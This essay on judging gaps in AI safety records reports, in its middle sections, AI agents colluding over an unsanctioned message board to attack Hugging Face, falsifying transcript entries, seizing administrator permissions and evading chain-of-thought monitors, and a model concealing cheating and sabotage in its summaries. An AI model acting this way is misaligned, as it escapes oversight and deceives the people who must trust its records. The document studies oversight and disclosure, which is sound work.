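The leaderboard's operator, LMArena, replied that every developer was free to submit more models, so it was not unfair if one ran more tests than another. It also saw no point in showing scores for unreleased models that the public could not try. That is a fair reason to keep those models out of the rankings, but the operator could still publish how many variants the developer tested for each score, so that readers could allow for luck.

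McCaslin and colleagues warn that similar problems could arise in safety testing. On a test of dangerous abilities, a company usually wants a low score rather than a high one. The lowest-scoring of 27 equally dangerous variants would look about two standard errors safer than it is.

### Reasons for withholding

Companies have good reasons to keep some details private, but most of them do not justify hiding the fact that a test took place.

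The most serious reason to leave details out of a report is that they could help someone build a weapon or get around a model's safeguards. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends withholding such material from the public but describing how the evaluators built and checked the test. Under STREAM, a company loses no marks for a sensitive omission if it shares the details with an independent party, such as a government AI institute, which then vouches for them in the report.

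An attacker learns almost nothing from an entry such as "one biological test, details withheld, seen by the UK AI Security Institute". Occasionally even a test's name would be dangerous, for instance if it identified an unfixed software flaw. In that case, the company could use a broader label until the danger had passed.

Trade secrets are a weaker reason. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that elicitation methods may be commercially valuable, but a competitor learns little from knowing that a company tested its model for hacking skills. A test's name might reveal an unannounced product, but companies publish system cards when they release a model, and by then the product should usually have been announced.

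Companies also worry that leaked test questions could end up in the training data of later models, which may then score well by remembering the answers. For this reason, the Canadian guidance recommends keeping a large share of the questions private. But a company can name a test without revealing any of its questions, and Reed and colleagues argue that publishing a single example is much less risky than publishing the whole set.

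A company could publish a numbered list of every test it ran and give a short reason for each result it withheld. Readers would still have to trust the company to list every test.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro's late card

Google publicly released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. In 2023, Google and other companies had promised the White House that they would publish reports, including safety evaluations, on all significant new public releases. Google said that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model's safety, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available.

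The company published a short model card in mid-April, about three weeks after the launch. A reader would have marked the card's absence as explained at the start of April, and the card as partly reported by the end of the month. The explanation was not very convincing, because the public was already using the model and the promise made no exception for experimental releases. Reed and colleagues assessed the version that came out on 27 June. Someone who read only that version would not have known about the delay.

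### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. The document covers four categories of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model. It defines three severity tiers for most of them.

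The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, complained in September that OpenAI had released three models since then without assigning any tiers. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the system cards for GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra had no sections matching the four categories. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with the law. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. According to the Midas Project, that framework does not cover loss of control.

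The wording of the new framework supports only part of the complaint. OpenAI commits to publishing "details" of its assessments in system cards or other reporting when a model launches, and says it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. It does not expressly promise to publish the tiers, and it commits to using them only "where appropriate and practicable". A missing tier is therefore weak evidence of a broken promise, but a missing loss-of-control assessment is stronger evidence unless OpenAI published the details elsewhere.

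Here is how the procedure applies to the GPT-6 Astra card:

| Expected item | What OpenAI published | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack risk (framework) | A rating of "critical" under the older framework, but no tier | Partly reported |
| Loss-of-control risk (framework) | Results on evading monitoring, but no tier or section on this risk | Partly reported |
| Manipulation risk (framework) | No section in the card; the framework describes the approach as exploratory and favours monitoring after release | Explained |
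| Nuclear weapons risk (framework) | No section in the card; according to the framework, a full study would require classified information | Explained |
| Conditions of the monitoring tests (STREAM, applied beyond chemistry and biology) | Mostly tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring | Reported |

The missing tier matters little for cyberattacks. A reader can make a good guess at it because "Critical," the highest rating in the older framework, is close in meaning to Tier 3 in the new one.

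Astra's tier for loss of control is harder to guess. In the system card, OpenAI reported that Astra models could, under adversarial conditions, evade its chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It added that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. The framework's description of Tier 2 includes reliably evading detection, even by this kind of monitor. A published tier would have disclosed whether OpenAI judged Astra's evasion reliable enough to count.

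A reader could find this gap only by comparing Astra's card with the framework. Comparing it with the GPT-5.6 cards would not have shown it, because those cards also lack the tiers. A fuller check would also look at whether the card includes what outside evaluators reported about testing Astra.

A company can reinterpret a written commitment after the fact. Fortune (2026) covered an earlier Midas Project complaint, from February, about safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI called the wording of its Preparedness Framework "ambiguous" and used the model's safety report to clarify it. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, and it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. That may have been the original intention, but a clarification published with the results is a poor basis for judging them.

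As of early December 2026, no regulator or court appears to have ruled publicly on the September complaint. California sued OpenAI in November, but that suit, announced in the California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), concerns cybersecurity incidents, including the Hugging Face attack. The first page of that suit's complaint cites laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53.

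## Testing whether a set of AI logs is complete

The Hugging Face attack also gave outsiders a chance to check whether an AI company had shown them every relevant log. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks found a way to exchange messages and then attacked Hugging Face's systems. About 1,200 agents used the main message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

OpenAI then let in three outside investigators. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what they found in six days at OpenAI's offices and how they tried to work out what was missing from their data. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they relied on transcripts, each recording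 one agent's actions and written reasoning, and on a copy of the message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files.

### How OpenAI chose the transcripts

OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts. The investigators asked for more, and the total rose to about 285. OpenAI had found these by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address.

A search like this finds agents that left obvious signs of an attack. It can miss an agent that did something nobody thought to search for, and it distorts any percentage calculated from the results. Suppose 1,000 agents use a message board and 600 of them join an attack. A search for signs of the attack might return 550 of the attackers and 50 of the other agents. Attackers would then make up 92% of the search results, but only 60% of the agents on the board.

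On 3 August the investigators proposed a broader set of data, but offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted, saying that the full set would take much longer to assemble. In their second draft, four days later, the investigators warned that they seemed to have data on only a minority of the activity related to the attack. OpenAI repeated their analysis, got a similar result and collected more transcripts.

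This time it searched the two models' transcripts from 7 to 13 July for the message board's location and supplied the 1,196 that matched, bringing the total to about 1,300. The search selected agents that had come across the board, whatever they did there, so the set included agents that stayed out of the attack. The investigators could now estimate what share had joined.

The larger set also helped the investigators correct mistakes. Until the third visit, they had thought the name of one of the leading agents referred to a phase of a project. They also learned only then that agents had successfully falsified entries in some transcripts.

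### Tracing messages to their authors

A stated rule does not prove that the search worked. To test the search, Wijk and colleagues picked messages at random from the message board and looked in the transcripts for the agent that had written each one.

The investigators first ran the test on the set of about 285. Only 15 of 100 random messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the investigators found who wrote three of those 15. OpenAI searched more closely and found who wrote six. It then drew 2,000 messages, kept about 300 that were clearly about the attack, and found who wrote 25% of them. The investigators repeated their own test on the final set, this time counting all 100 messages, whatever their subject.

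| Transcripts | Test | Traced | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 285 | Investigators' search | 3 of 15 | 20% | 4–48% |
| About 285 | OpenAI's closer search | 6 of 15 | 40% | 16–68% |
| About 285 | OpenAI's larger sample | About 75 of 300 | 25% | 20–30% |
| About 1,300 | Exact action found | 93 of 100 | 93% | 86–97% |
| About 1,300 | At least a likely author found | 99 of 100 | 99% | 95–100% |

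Fifteen messages were too few to estimate precisely what share of the messages about the attack the transcripts covered. If OpenAI's count of six was right, the share could still have been as high as 68%. The larger sample ruled out a share that high.

The intervals account for chance in which messages were sampled, but not for the search missing a message's author. With the same sample, OpenAI doubled the count from three to six by searching more thoroughly. An untraced message is therefore weaker evidence of a missing transcript than it first appears.

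In the final test, only one message had no likely author. The upper limit on *p*, the share of messages written by agents outside the set, is the value at which a result this good would occur 2.5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^100 + 100*p*(1 − *p*)^99 = 0.025, which gives *p* ≈ 0.054.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the relevant activity on the board. Their best estimate was 99%, but the sample alone cannot quite rule out 94.6%.

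Six messages had a likely author but no exact match. Some were sent between half an hour and three and a half hours after the likely author's transcript ended. Two came from periods missing from the record because an agent's container, the software environment it worked in, had reset to an earlier state. (The published breakdown of the six adds up to seven, perhaps because it counts one message twice.) The investigators therefore gave a lower figure, a bit over 90%, for their coverage of what the agents actually did on the board. A separate estimate, based on how long the resets lasted, put the loss from resets alone at 3–4%.

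Tracing messages is also a poor way to find agents that wrote little. The board held about 63,000 messages that were not files. If 50 agents had written one message each and all their transcripts were missing, a sample of 100 messages would have had about an 8% chance of including any of theirs. Tracing could not have found an agent that read the board but wrote nothing.

### What the test could not reach

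OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. According to a presentation by OpenAI staff, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's systems after 13 July. The investigation did not cover either of these, or whether agents had used the same board to attack anyone else. The final set of transcripts could be nearly complete for one week in July and still contain almost nothing about the months before.

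The copy of the message board may also have been incomplete or altered. OpenAI made it on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had obtained administrator permissions on the computers running the board, so they could probably delete or edit messages. A deleted message cannot appear in a random sample. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages but never succeed, and thought the agents had little reason to do so. However, the investigators had no transcripts from the days when agents held those permissions.

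Much of the evidence that the records were intact came from the records themselves. The blogger thezvi (2026) titled one section of *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* "The Transcripts Say That The Transcripts Could Not Be Tampered With". Agents had falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. The investigators found only small cases that were easy to spot, and they argue that if agents had managed something far more ambitious, there would probably have been intermediate cases too. That argument is sensible, but it cannot exclude tampering good enough to leave no trace.

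Hugging Face published a post-mortem in July with material from its own systems, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Checking whether attacks in Hugging Face's logs also appear in the transcripts would be a useful second test, because OpenAI did not choose what those logs contained.

Many transcripts also ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. They used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. In *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, Perrigo (2026) reported that the investigators warned this reliance could weaken the investigation.

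One AI reader left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The AI readers also tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, making up about 5% of the agents involved, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

This affects the tracing test less than the rest of the report, because a person can check a claimed match by looking up the action in the transcript. It is much harder to check an AI agent's claim that it searched 1,300 transcripts and found no sign of some behaviour.

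### The redaction summary statement

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms of their work. Readers could not normally tell whether OpenAI had cut something important. The first page therefore includes a redaction summary statement, in which the investigators say that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

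When OpenAI wanted something removed, the two sides tried to agree on wording that would tell readers about the cut. The statement covers any important cuts where they could not agree. If OpenAI had insisted on hiding such a cut, the investigators could not honestly have published the statement in this form. Readers could have inferred from its absence that something important was missing, without learning what it was.

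The noted redactions include details of how OpenAI trained and used the main model. OpenAI also allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased other passages and marked the paraphrases.

This improved on an earlier arrangement. In June, METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, noting that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the post. Readers therefore knew that OpenAI had a veto, but not whether it had used the veto to remove anything important.

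The August statement has limits too. It depends on the investigators' view of what was important, and it covers only what OpenAI removed from the report, not what OpenAI never showed them. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign of redaction. The investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, and readers cannot tell from a statement about redactions how much those changes softened the report.

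### Scope, time and the case for accepting limits

The main objection to the investigation is that OpenAI decided so much of it. OpenAI set the dates, originally planned for two days on site, and agreed to only seven questions, one of which it had added itself. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to prevent another attack.

Readers have to rely on OpenAI's own report for most of that. Forlini notes that the report covers a longer period, from before the attack to the days after, but omits the prompt that OpenAI gave the agents. Thezvi was disappointed by how little it included about decision-making and safety culture. The outside investigators could not fill these gaps, and they did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

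They were short of time even for the questions they were allowed to ask. They ran 12 AI searches of the full set for particular kinds of behaviour, but did not have time to read much of the analysis from several of them, including a search for agents evading security checks.

The investigators reply that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and that a harsh report might discourage the next company from letting outsiders in. They acknowledge that these incentives affected their judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions. They also consider OpenAI's openness a strong precedent, since it shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts while its own inquiry was still under way.

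That is a good reason to accept a narrow investigation rather than none, but a less convincing reason to soften the findings. The investigators' experience suggests that a company can keep cooperating after a candid report. They described the gaps in their data in writing, and OpenAI responded by inviting them back with much better data. Whether companies should be free to refuse such access is a separate question from whether they must report the incident.

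### When AI agents keep the records

OpenAI kept the records in this investigation, but AI agents also keep records for their users. An agent may write progress notes, summarise its work and tell the user whether the task succeeded. Someone who reads only those accounts has the same difficulty detecting omissions as someone who reads only a company's system card.

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, came with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour. One concerned the summaries a model writes during a long task so that it can continue from a shorter version of its earlier work. Constantin's *Not solved* (2026) says that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol added instructions to these summaries to hide mistakes and to invent missing data without disclosing it. 凤凰网's Chinese-language *OpenAI披露GPT-5.6 Sol异常行为* (2026) adds that the agents that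 continued the work did not always follow such instructions, and that OpenAI first caught the behaviour by monitoring its training runs.

The UK AI Security Institute found similar omissions in what the same model told users. As Forkast reports, GPT-5.6 Sol often played down or left out cheating in its summaries while describing it as cheating in its private reasoning. In 76% of the cases where it carried on with sabotage, it reasoned about the sabotage but did not disclose it. The institute could detect the omissions because it could compare the summaries with the model's private reasoning.

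Training may make these accounts more honest. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to report where it had broken instructions or cut corners. The researchers found that its confessions were very likely to be accurate and attributed most errors to honest confusion. But they needed a separate judgment of whether the model had followed its instructions to measure that accuracy, so an overseer who has only the confession cannot make the same check.

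The overseen system should therefore never write the only copy of the record. A separate system should log the agent's actions where the agent cannot change the log, so that the overseer can trace actions from it to the agent's own account. Tamper-evident storage can help protect the log afterwards. In the July incident, agents edited some logs they could reach, but this did not affect OpenAI's transcripts, which came from a different mechanism. Some transcripts still contained false entries because the agents had found ways to interfere with the recording itself.

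## Deciding what a gap in the record means

An overseer who finds that a test result is missing has to decide what the gap is evidence of, often without knowing whether the record-keeper has the result. Economists have a well-known argument that readers should take silence as the worst possible news, but it assumes the reader knows that the record-keeper has the result.

### The unravelling argument

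Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates the argument with a seller of boxed apples. A box can hold from 0 to 100 apples, and buyers know that the seller knows the number. Labelling a box costs nothing, and the seller can leave the label off but can't lie on it.

Suppose a box is equally likely to hold any number of apples from 0 to 100, and buyers at first assume that an unlabelled box holds the average, 50. Any seller with more than 50 does better by labelling the box. The unlabelled boxes then hold between 0 and 50 apples, or 25 on average, so buyers lower what they will pay. Sellers with 26 to 50 apples now start labelling too, which brings the average down to about 12. This continues until only sellers of empty boxes have no reason to label them, so buyers can take a missing label to mean an empty box. Economists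 call this unravelling.

The same reasoning applies to vague labels. Buyers in Grossman's model take "at least six apples" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have claimed at least seven. If a system card gives a model's score on a dangerous task as "below 50%", readers should likewise assume a score just under 50%.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reached the same conclusion about a salesman with several pieces of information about a product. The buyer adopts "extreme skepticism", and the salesman responds by disclosing everything. Milgrom acknowledges that this requires a strong assumption, that the buyer can verify both the product information and the statement "I have reported everything I know". An overseer who could verify that statement would already know whether the record was complete.

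Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a limited amount of information. The salesman then reports the most favourable items, up to that limit, and the buyer assumes that no unreported item is better than the worst one reported.

### When there may be nothing to disclose

A company that publishes no result may not have one. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, tried to explain why managers withhold information that would move the share price without affecting future earnings. Jiang (2025), in *Module 4*, lecture notes that draw on Dye's work, shows how doubt about whether managers have any information protects those who do.

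Let *p* be the probability that a company has no result. Investors cannot distinguish a company with no result from one that is hiding a bad one, so they value every silent company at the average for the whole silent group. A company with a result publishes it only if it is better than that average, *y*. The cutoff satisfies

*p*(μ − *y*) = (1 − *p*) × ∫ *F*(*x*) d*x*,

where μ is the average result, *F*(*x*) is the share of results at or below *x*, and the integral runs from the worst possible result up to *y*. If safety scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, μ is 1/2 and the integral is *y*²/2, which gives

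*y* = √*p* / (1 + √*p*).

Here are the cutoffs on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Chance that the company has no result | Companies hide scores below |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 1% | 9 |
| 10% | 24 |
| 25% | 33 |
| 50% | 41 |

If every company is certain to have a result, none of them hides its score. But if there is even a 1% chance that a company has no result, about 9% of the companies with results can hide them.

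The cost of publishing has a similar effect. Jiang describes a second model in which every company has a result but disclosing it costs *c*. With evenly spread scores, a company at the cutoff *x* does equally well by publishing, which gets it *x* − *c*, or staying silent, which gets it *x*/2, so *x* = 2*c*. A cost worth 5 points would keep scores below 10 out of the record.

A company's silence becomes more suspicious as it becomes less plausible that the company still has no result. According to Jiang, companies are therefore more likely to disclose bad news as their earnings announcement approaches. Similarly, a missing safety result is weak evidence of withholding in the week of a model's launch and stronger evidence a year later.

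### Estimating from silence

Suppose 20% of AI models would fail a particular safety test, and companies publish 95% of passes but only 40% of failures. The table shows the outcomes for 1,000 models if companies test all of them and if they test a random half.

| | All models tested | Half the models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, result published | 760 | 380 |
| Failed, result published | 80 | 40 |
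| Passed, result withheld | 40 | 20 |
| Failed, result withheld | 120 | 60 |
| Not tested, would have passed | 0 | 400 |
| Not tested, would have failed | 0 | 100 |
| Chance that a model with no published result is bad | 120/160 = 75% | 160/580 ≈ 28% |
| Chance that its company is hiding a failure | 120/160 = 75% | 60/580 ≈ 10% |

If companies test every model, silence makes a bad result 75% likely. If they test only half, the figure is about 28%, not much higher than the 20% the overseer started with. The 28% would be higher if companies tended to skip tests they expected to fail.

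The last two rows give a 28% chance that a model is dangerous and a 10% chance that the company is hiding a failure. The first may well justify requiring a test before the company can sell the model, but the second is far too low to justify accusing the company of concealment.

Proof that the company ran the test raises the chance of a failure from 28% to 75%, even if the overseer never sees the score. An outside tester's invoice could provide that proof. The evidence has to be good, because a remaining 10% chance that nobody ran the test would lower the chance of a failure to about 52%.

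The estimate also depends on how much more often the company withholds bad results than good ones. Before the overseer notices the gap, the odds of a bad result are 1 to 4. Companies withhold 60% of failures and 5% of passes, a ratio of 12, so the odds rise to 12 to 4, a 75% chance of a bad result. If a company withholds every result of its biological tests for security reasons, the ratio is 1 and the gap is not evidence of failure.

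The antidepressant trials that Turner and colleagues studied are a real example of these rates. The FDA's files showed that all 74 trials had taken place. No paper appeared for 22 of the 36 trials (61%) that the FDA had judged negative or questionable, compared with 1 of the 38 positive ones (3%). So 22 of the 23 unpublished trials (96%) were negative or questionable.

### Readers who trust silence too much

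*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports laboratory experiments using a simple game in which a sender with private information decides whether to disclose it to a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to react, and on average their expectations were right. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough when senders disclosed nothing.

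Feedback helps receivers learn what to infer from silence. Suppose each sender has a number from 1 to 5 and wants the receiver to guess high. If receivers guess 2.5 when a sender discloses nothing, senders with a 1 or a 2 will stay silent, and the average hidden number will be 1.5. Receivers who learn the hidden number after each round will eventually lower their guess to 1.5. Senders with a 2 then do better by disclosing it, and only the 1s stay hidden. Without feedback, receivers may go on guessing 2.5, so senders with a 2 still do better by hiding it.

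Most overseers get little feedback, because they seldom learn what a missing entry contained. They can get some from old cases in which the full record eventually came out, as it did for the antidepressants.

Partial disclosure can also mislead readers. In the experiment reported in *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders who could disclose two attributes instead of one revealed more unfavourable information, because they expected receivers to be suspicious if they saw only one. But the receivers did not become more suspicious.

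*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) compared hiding bad evidence with picking out the best. Senders saw 1, 3, 10 or 50 pieces of evidence and could disclose at most one or three, depending on the game. When senders could disclose everything, they often held back the bad evidence. When they had far more than they could disclose, they almost always disclosed as many items as they were allowed, all of them favourable.

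Receivers were more sceptical when the sender had more to choose from, but they still guessed too high in every version. Their errors were about as large for selected evidence as for concealed evidence. Selection caused more error overall because it was much more common.

For the same reason, Farina and colleagues expect little benefit from rules that require senders to disclose a fixed number of items. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of passing any given test, and its developer must publish three results. If the developer ran only three tests, the chance of having three passes to publish is 0.8%. If it ran 50, the chance is 99.9%. The receivers in the experiment knew how much evidence the sender had, but someone reading a system card usually doesn't know how many tests the developer ran.

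### Adverse inference in court

A court draws an adverse inference when it treats missing evidence as unfavourable to the party that should have produced it. For lost electronic records, US federal courts follow Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which took its current form in December 2015.

As *Amended Rule 37(e)* sets out, a court can act under the rule only if a party should have preserved the records for a current or expected lawsuit, lost them because it did not take reasonable steps, and nobody can restore or replace them. If the loss harms the other side, the court can order measures "no greater than necessary" to repair the harm.

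The court may impose harsher measures only if it finds that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence. According to the text that the e-Discovery Team reproduces, the court may then presume that the lost information was unfavourable to that party, tell the jury that it may or must do so, or decide the case against that party.

If an AI company is being sued over a model and its test logs disappear, the court can presume that the logs were damaging to the company if a manager deleted them to keep them from the other side. If an employee forgot to switch off automatic deletion, the court can repair the harm but cannot make that presumption.

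*Rule 37(e)* (2015) lists the First, Second, Sixth and Ninth Circuits among the federal appeals courts that had held before 2015 that negligence could be enough, without intent. It also states that the new rule leaves the law on physical evidence unchanged.

The rule's drafters, quoted in *Failure to Take Reasonable Steps to Preserve Electronically Stored Information*, made the change partly because the differing standards had "caused litigants to expend excessive effort" on preserving records. Intent also affects what a gap suggests about the missing files. Someone who deletes files to keep them out of court probably expects them to be damaging, while a careless employee is about as likely to lose helpful files as harmful ones.

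Arguments about missing evidence can also mislead a court. Fluet and Lanzi's *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* models a trial in which each side can question the other to persuade the court that its opponent withheld evidence. Without suitable safeguards, this questioning made the court's decisions worse in the model.

Regulators and readers can respond to a gap without first proving that it was deliberate. If a company carelessly loses the only evidence that its model is safe, a regulator can ask for a new test without presuming the old one went badly.

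### Could punishing silence discourage testing?

A company can avoid having bad results to disclose by not running the test. *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1984) is the classic source for this objection to disclosure rules.

Suppose a company thinks its model has a 20% chance of failing a test. A published pass would bring in $10 million of extra sales, and a published failure would cost $60 million. If the company has to publish the result, testing is worth 0.8 × $10 million − 0.2 × $60 million, or −$4 million on average, so it skips the test. If it could hide a failure at no cost, testing would be worth $8 million on average, and the company would go ahead. The public would not hear about a failure, but the company would know it had something to fix.

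The best policy is to require the company to run the test as well as report the result. The company then can't avoid bad news by not testing, and the overseer has less reason to accept "we never ran it" as an innocent explanation. The requirement needs to specify the test in some detail, because a company with a vague duty to test could choose an easy test. *Test Design* (2019) points out that sellers choose strategically what to test as well as what to disclose.

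No regulator can list every test worth running, so the objection still partly applies to exploratory work. A company that looks for new dangers on its own initiative should probably face milder consequences for what it finds than one that fails a required test.

Heavier penalties for silence can also backfire when the seller already has the information. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models a seller who owes buyers damages if caught withholding an estimate of an asset's value. Raising the damages, or the chance of being caught, made the seller disclose less often, probably because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset whose seller stays silent. If so, the result may not apply to fines, which go to the government instead of the buyers.

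### Innocent explanations to rule out

Before alleging concealment, an overseer should work through the following explanations. The first few usually need the least help from the record-keeper.

1. The entry is in the record under another name. Companies rename tests and combine results, so the overseer should search appendices, companion reports and later versions.
2. The record did not have to include it. The test may fall outside the stated scope or dates, or the incident may be too small to be material.
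3. The entry is not due yet.
4. The activity never took place. The overseer needs an invoice, a computing record or some other sign that someone ran the test. If the company had a duty to run it, skipping it is a breach, but a different one from hiding the result.
5. The test broke down. The overseer should ask when staff recorded the fault, and whether they also threw out good results affected by the same fault.
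6. The record-keeper lost the entry by accident. A deletion schedule that predates the test supports this explanation, especially if favourable records from the same period have gone too.
7. The record-keeper has a good reason for secrecy. It can show the result to an independent party, who can confirm the reason without publishing the details. If it refuses to do even that, and the overseer has ruled out the other six explanations, concealment becomes the most likely one.

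## Preregistration of trials and evaluations

Several of these explanations are hard to rule out because the overseer has to work out afterwards what the record-keeper had planned. Preregistration means depositing a dated plan with someone else before the results exist. Readers can then compare the report with the plan, and can tell if a report is missing.

### What a registry holds

Most sponsors of US trials use ClinicalTrials.gov, run by the National Library of Medicine. The sponsor enters the treatments, the planned number of patients, what it will measure and when, and the date it expects to finish. The registry gives the trial a number that anyone can search for. If the sponsor edits the entry, the registry keeps the old version with its date, so a reader can see, for example, that the main outcome changed a month after the last patient's final visit.

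The plan should name one main outcome. Suppose a company tests a useless drug on 10 independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a significant difference by luck. Half of these flukes would favour the drug, so the chance of at least one in its favour is 1 − 0.975^10, or about 22%. If the company has to name one outcome in advance, that chance falls to 2.5%. It can still report the other nine, as long as it labels them as secondary.

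Some trials need several main outcomes. If a trial has 10, testing each at the 0.5% level instead of 5% keeps the overall chance of a fluke at about 5%, but the trial then needs more patients to detect a real effect.

### The rules for trials

In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, a group of leading journals, announced that its members would publish a trial starting after 1 July 2005 only if it had been publicly registered before the first patient enrolled.

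A 2007 US law made registration compulsory for many drug and medical device trials and required sponsors to post results. Results are generally due within a year of the primary completion date, when researchers collect the last data on the main outcome. A 2016 rule, which took effect in January 2017, extended the duty to post results to products that the FDA has not approved, so it now applies whether or not a product reaches the market (Foley & Lardner, *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement*). This matters because a company has little reason to publicise the trials of a drug it has abandoned.

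Compliance with results reporting is still incomplete. The FDA's figure of 29.6% for missing results covers only studies past their deadline. In March 2026, the agency sent reminders about more than 3,000 trials, some of which may have had results held up in the registry's quality review.

An independent tracker shows 21.5% of results missing, according to TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities*. TranspariMED, which campaigns for trial reporting, blames the law, because the FDA has to search each trial's files to establish whether the law covers it. King & Spalding's *FDA reminds sponsors and researchers to disclose clinical trial results to ClinicalTrials.gov* points out that the FDA did not give the period it had examined, so the FDA's figure can't show whether compliance is improving. Compliance probably is improving, since DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020)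 found no results for about 36% of trials due by September 2019, though they used a different method.

Results that do appear are often late. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, examined 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved between 2016 and 2024 and found that results took more than a year to post on average. Some of these delays may have been legal, because sponsors can certify a delay or ask for an extension.

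### Notices without fines

The FDA first sends the sponsor a pre-notice letter, which gives it 30 days before a further review. If the agency then finds a violation, it can issue a public notice of noncompliance. A sponsor that does not correct the violation within another 30 days risks a fine of up to $10,000 a day, or more than $3.6 million a year, before adjustment for inflation.

The agency has rarely gone that far. It sent 232 pre-notices between 2013 and spring 2026, according to McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*. That is less than a tenth of the number of trials covered by the March messages alone. In July 2026, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page listed eight formal notices and no fines. After Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM), a campaign group, petitioned for tougher enforcement, the agency agreed to publish its pre-notices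 but refused to impose fines, citing its discretion, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

It can be unclear why a result is missing. In March 2026, the FDA sent a pre-notice about Duchesnay's trial of Diclegis, a drug for nausea in pregnancy, in pregnant adolescents. Duchesnay had entered results in the registry's system as recently as June 2022 but had not completed the submission. That looks more like unfinished paperwork than a plan to hide the results, although the public could not see them either way. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that the FDA sent noncompliance letters to Duchesnay and another company, Addex, in October.

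Lawyers who follow the FDA tend to blame disorganisation for unreported trial results. Wicks and Clissold (2026), in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*, mention missed deadlines, staff turnover and sponsors that no longer exist. Lawyers who advise sponsors have an interest in that explanation, but it has some support. Tidmarsh, then head of the agency's drug centre, reports in *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity* that large companies generally report results better than academic medical centres do, even though the companies usually have more money riding on a result. A company with a good overall record could still be hiding one embarrassing trial.

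Campaigners disagree about whether reminders will be enough. TranspariMED expects the March messages to get hundreds of missing results reported, and says that similar reminders have worked in Europe. Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania told the New York Times that the FDA should "just drop the hammer on this" and impose fines. UAEM sent its own reminders to 39 sponsors, and their compliance rose by an average of 2.17% between December 2025 and March 2026, according to UAEM's *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* (2026). An increase that small might have happened without the reminders.

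### Does registration change what gets reported?

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later.

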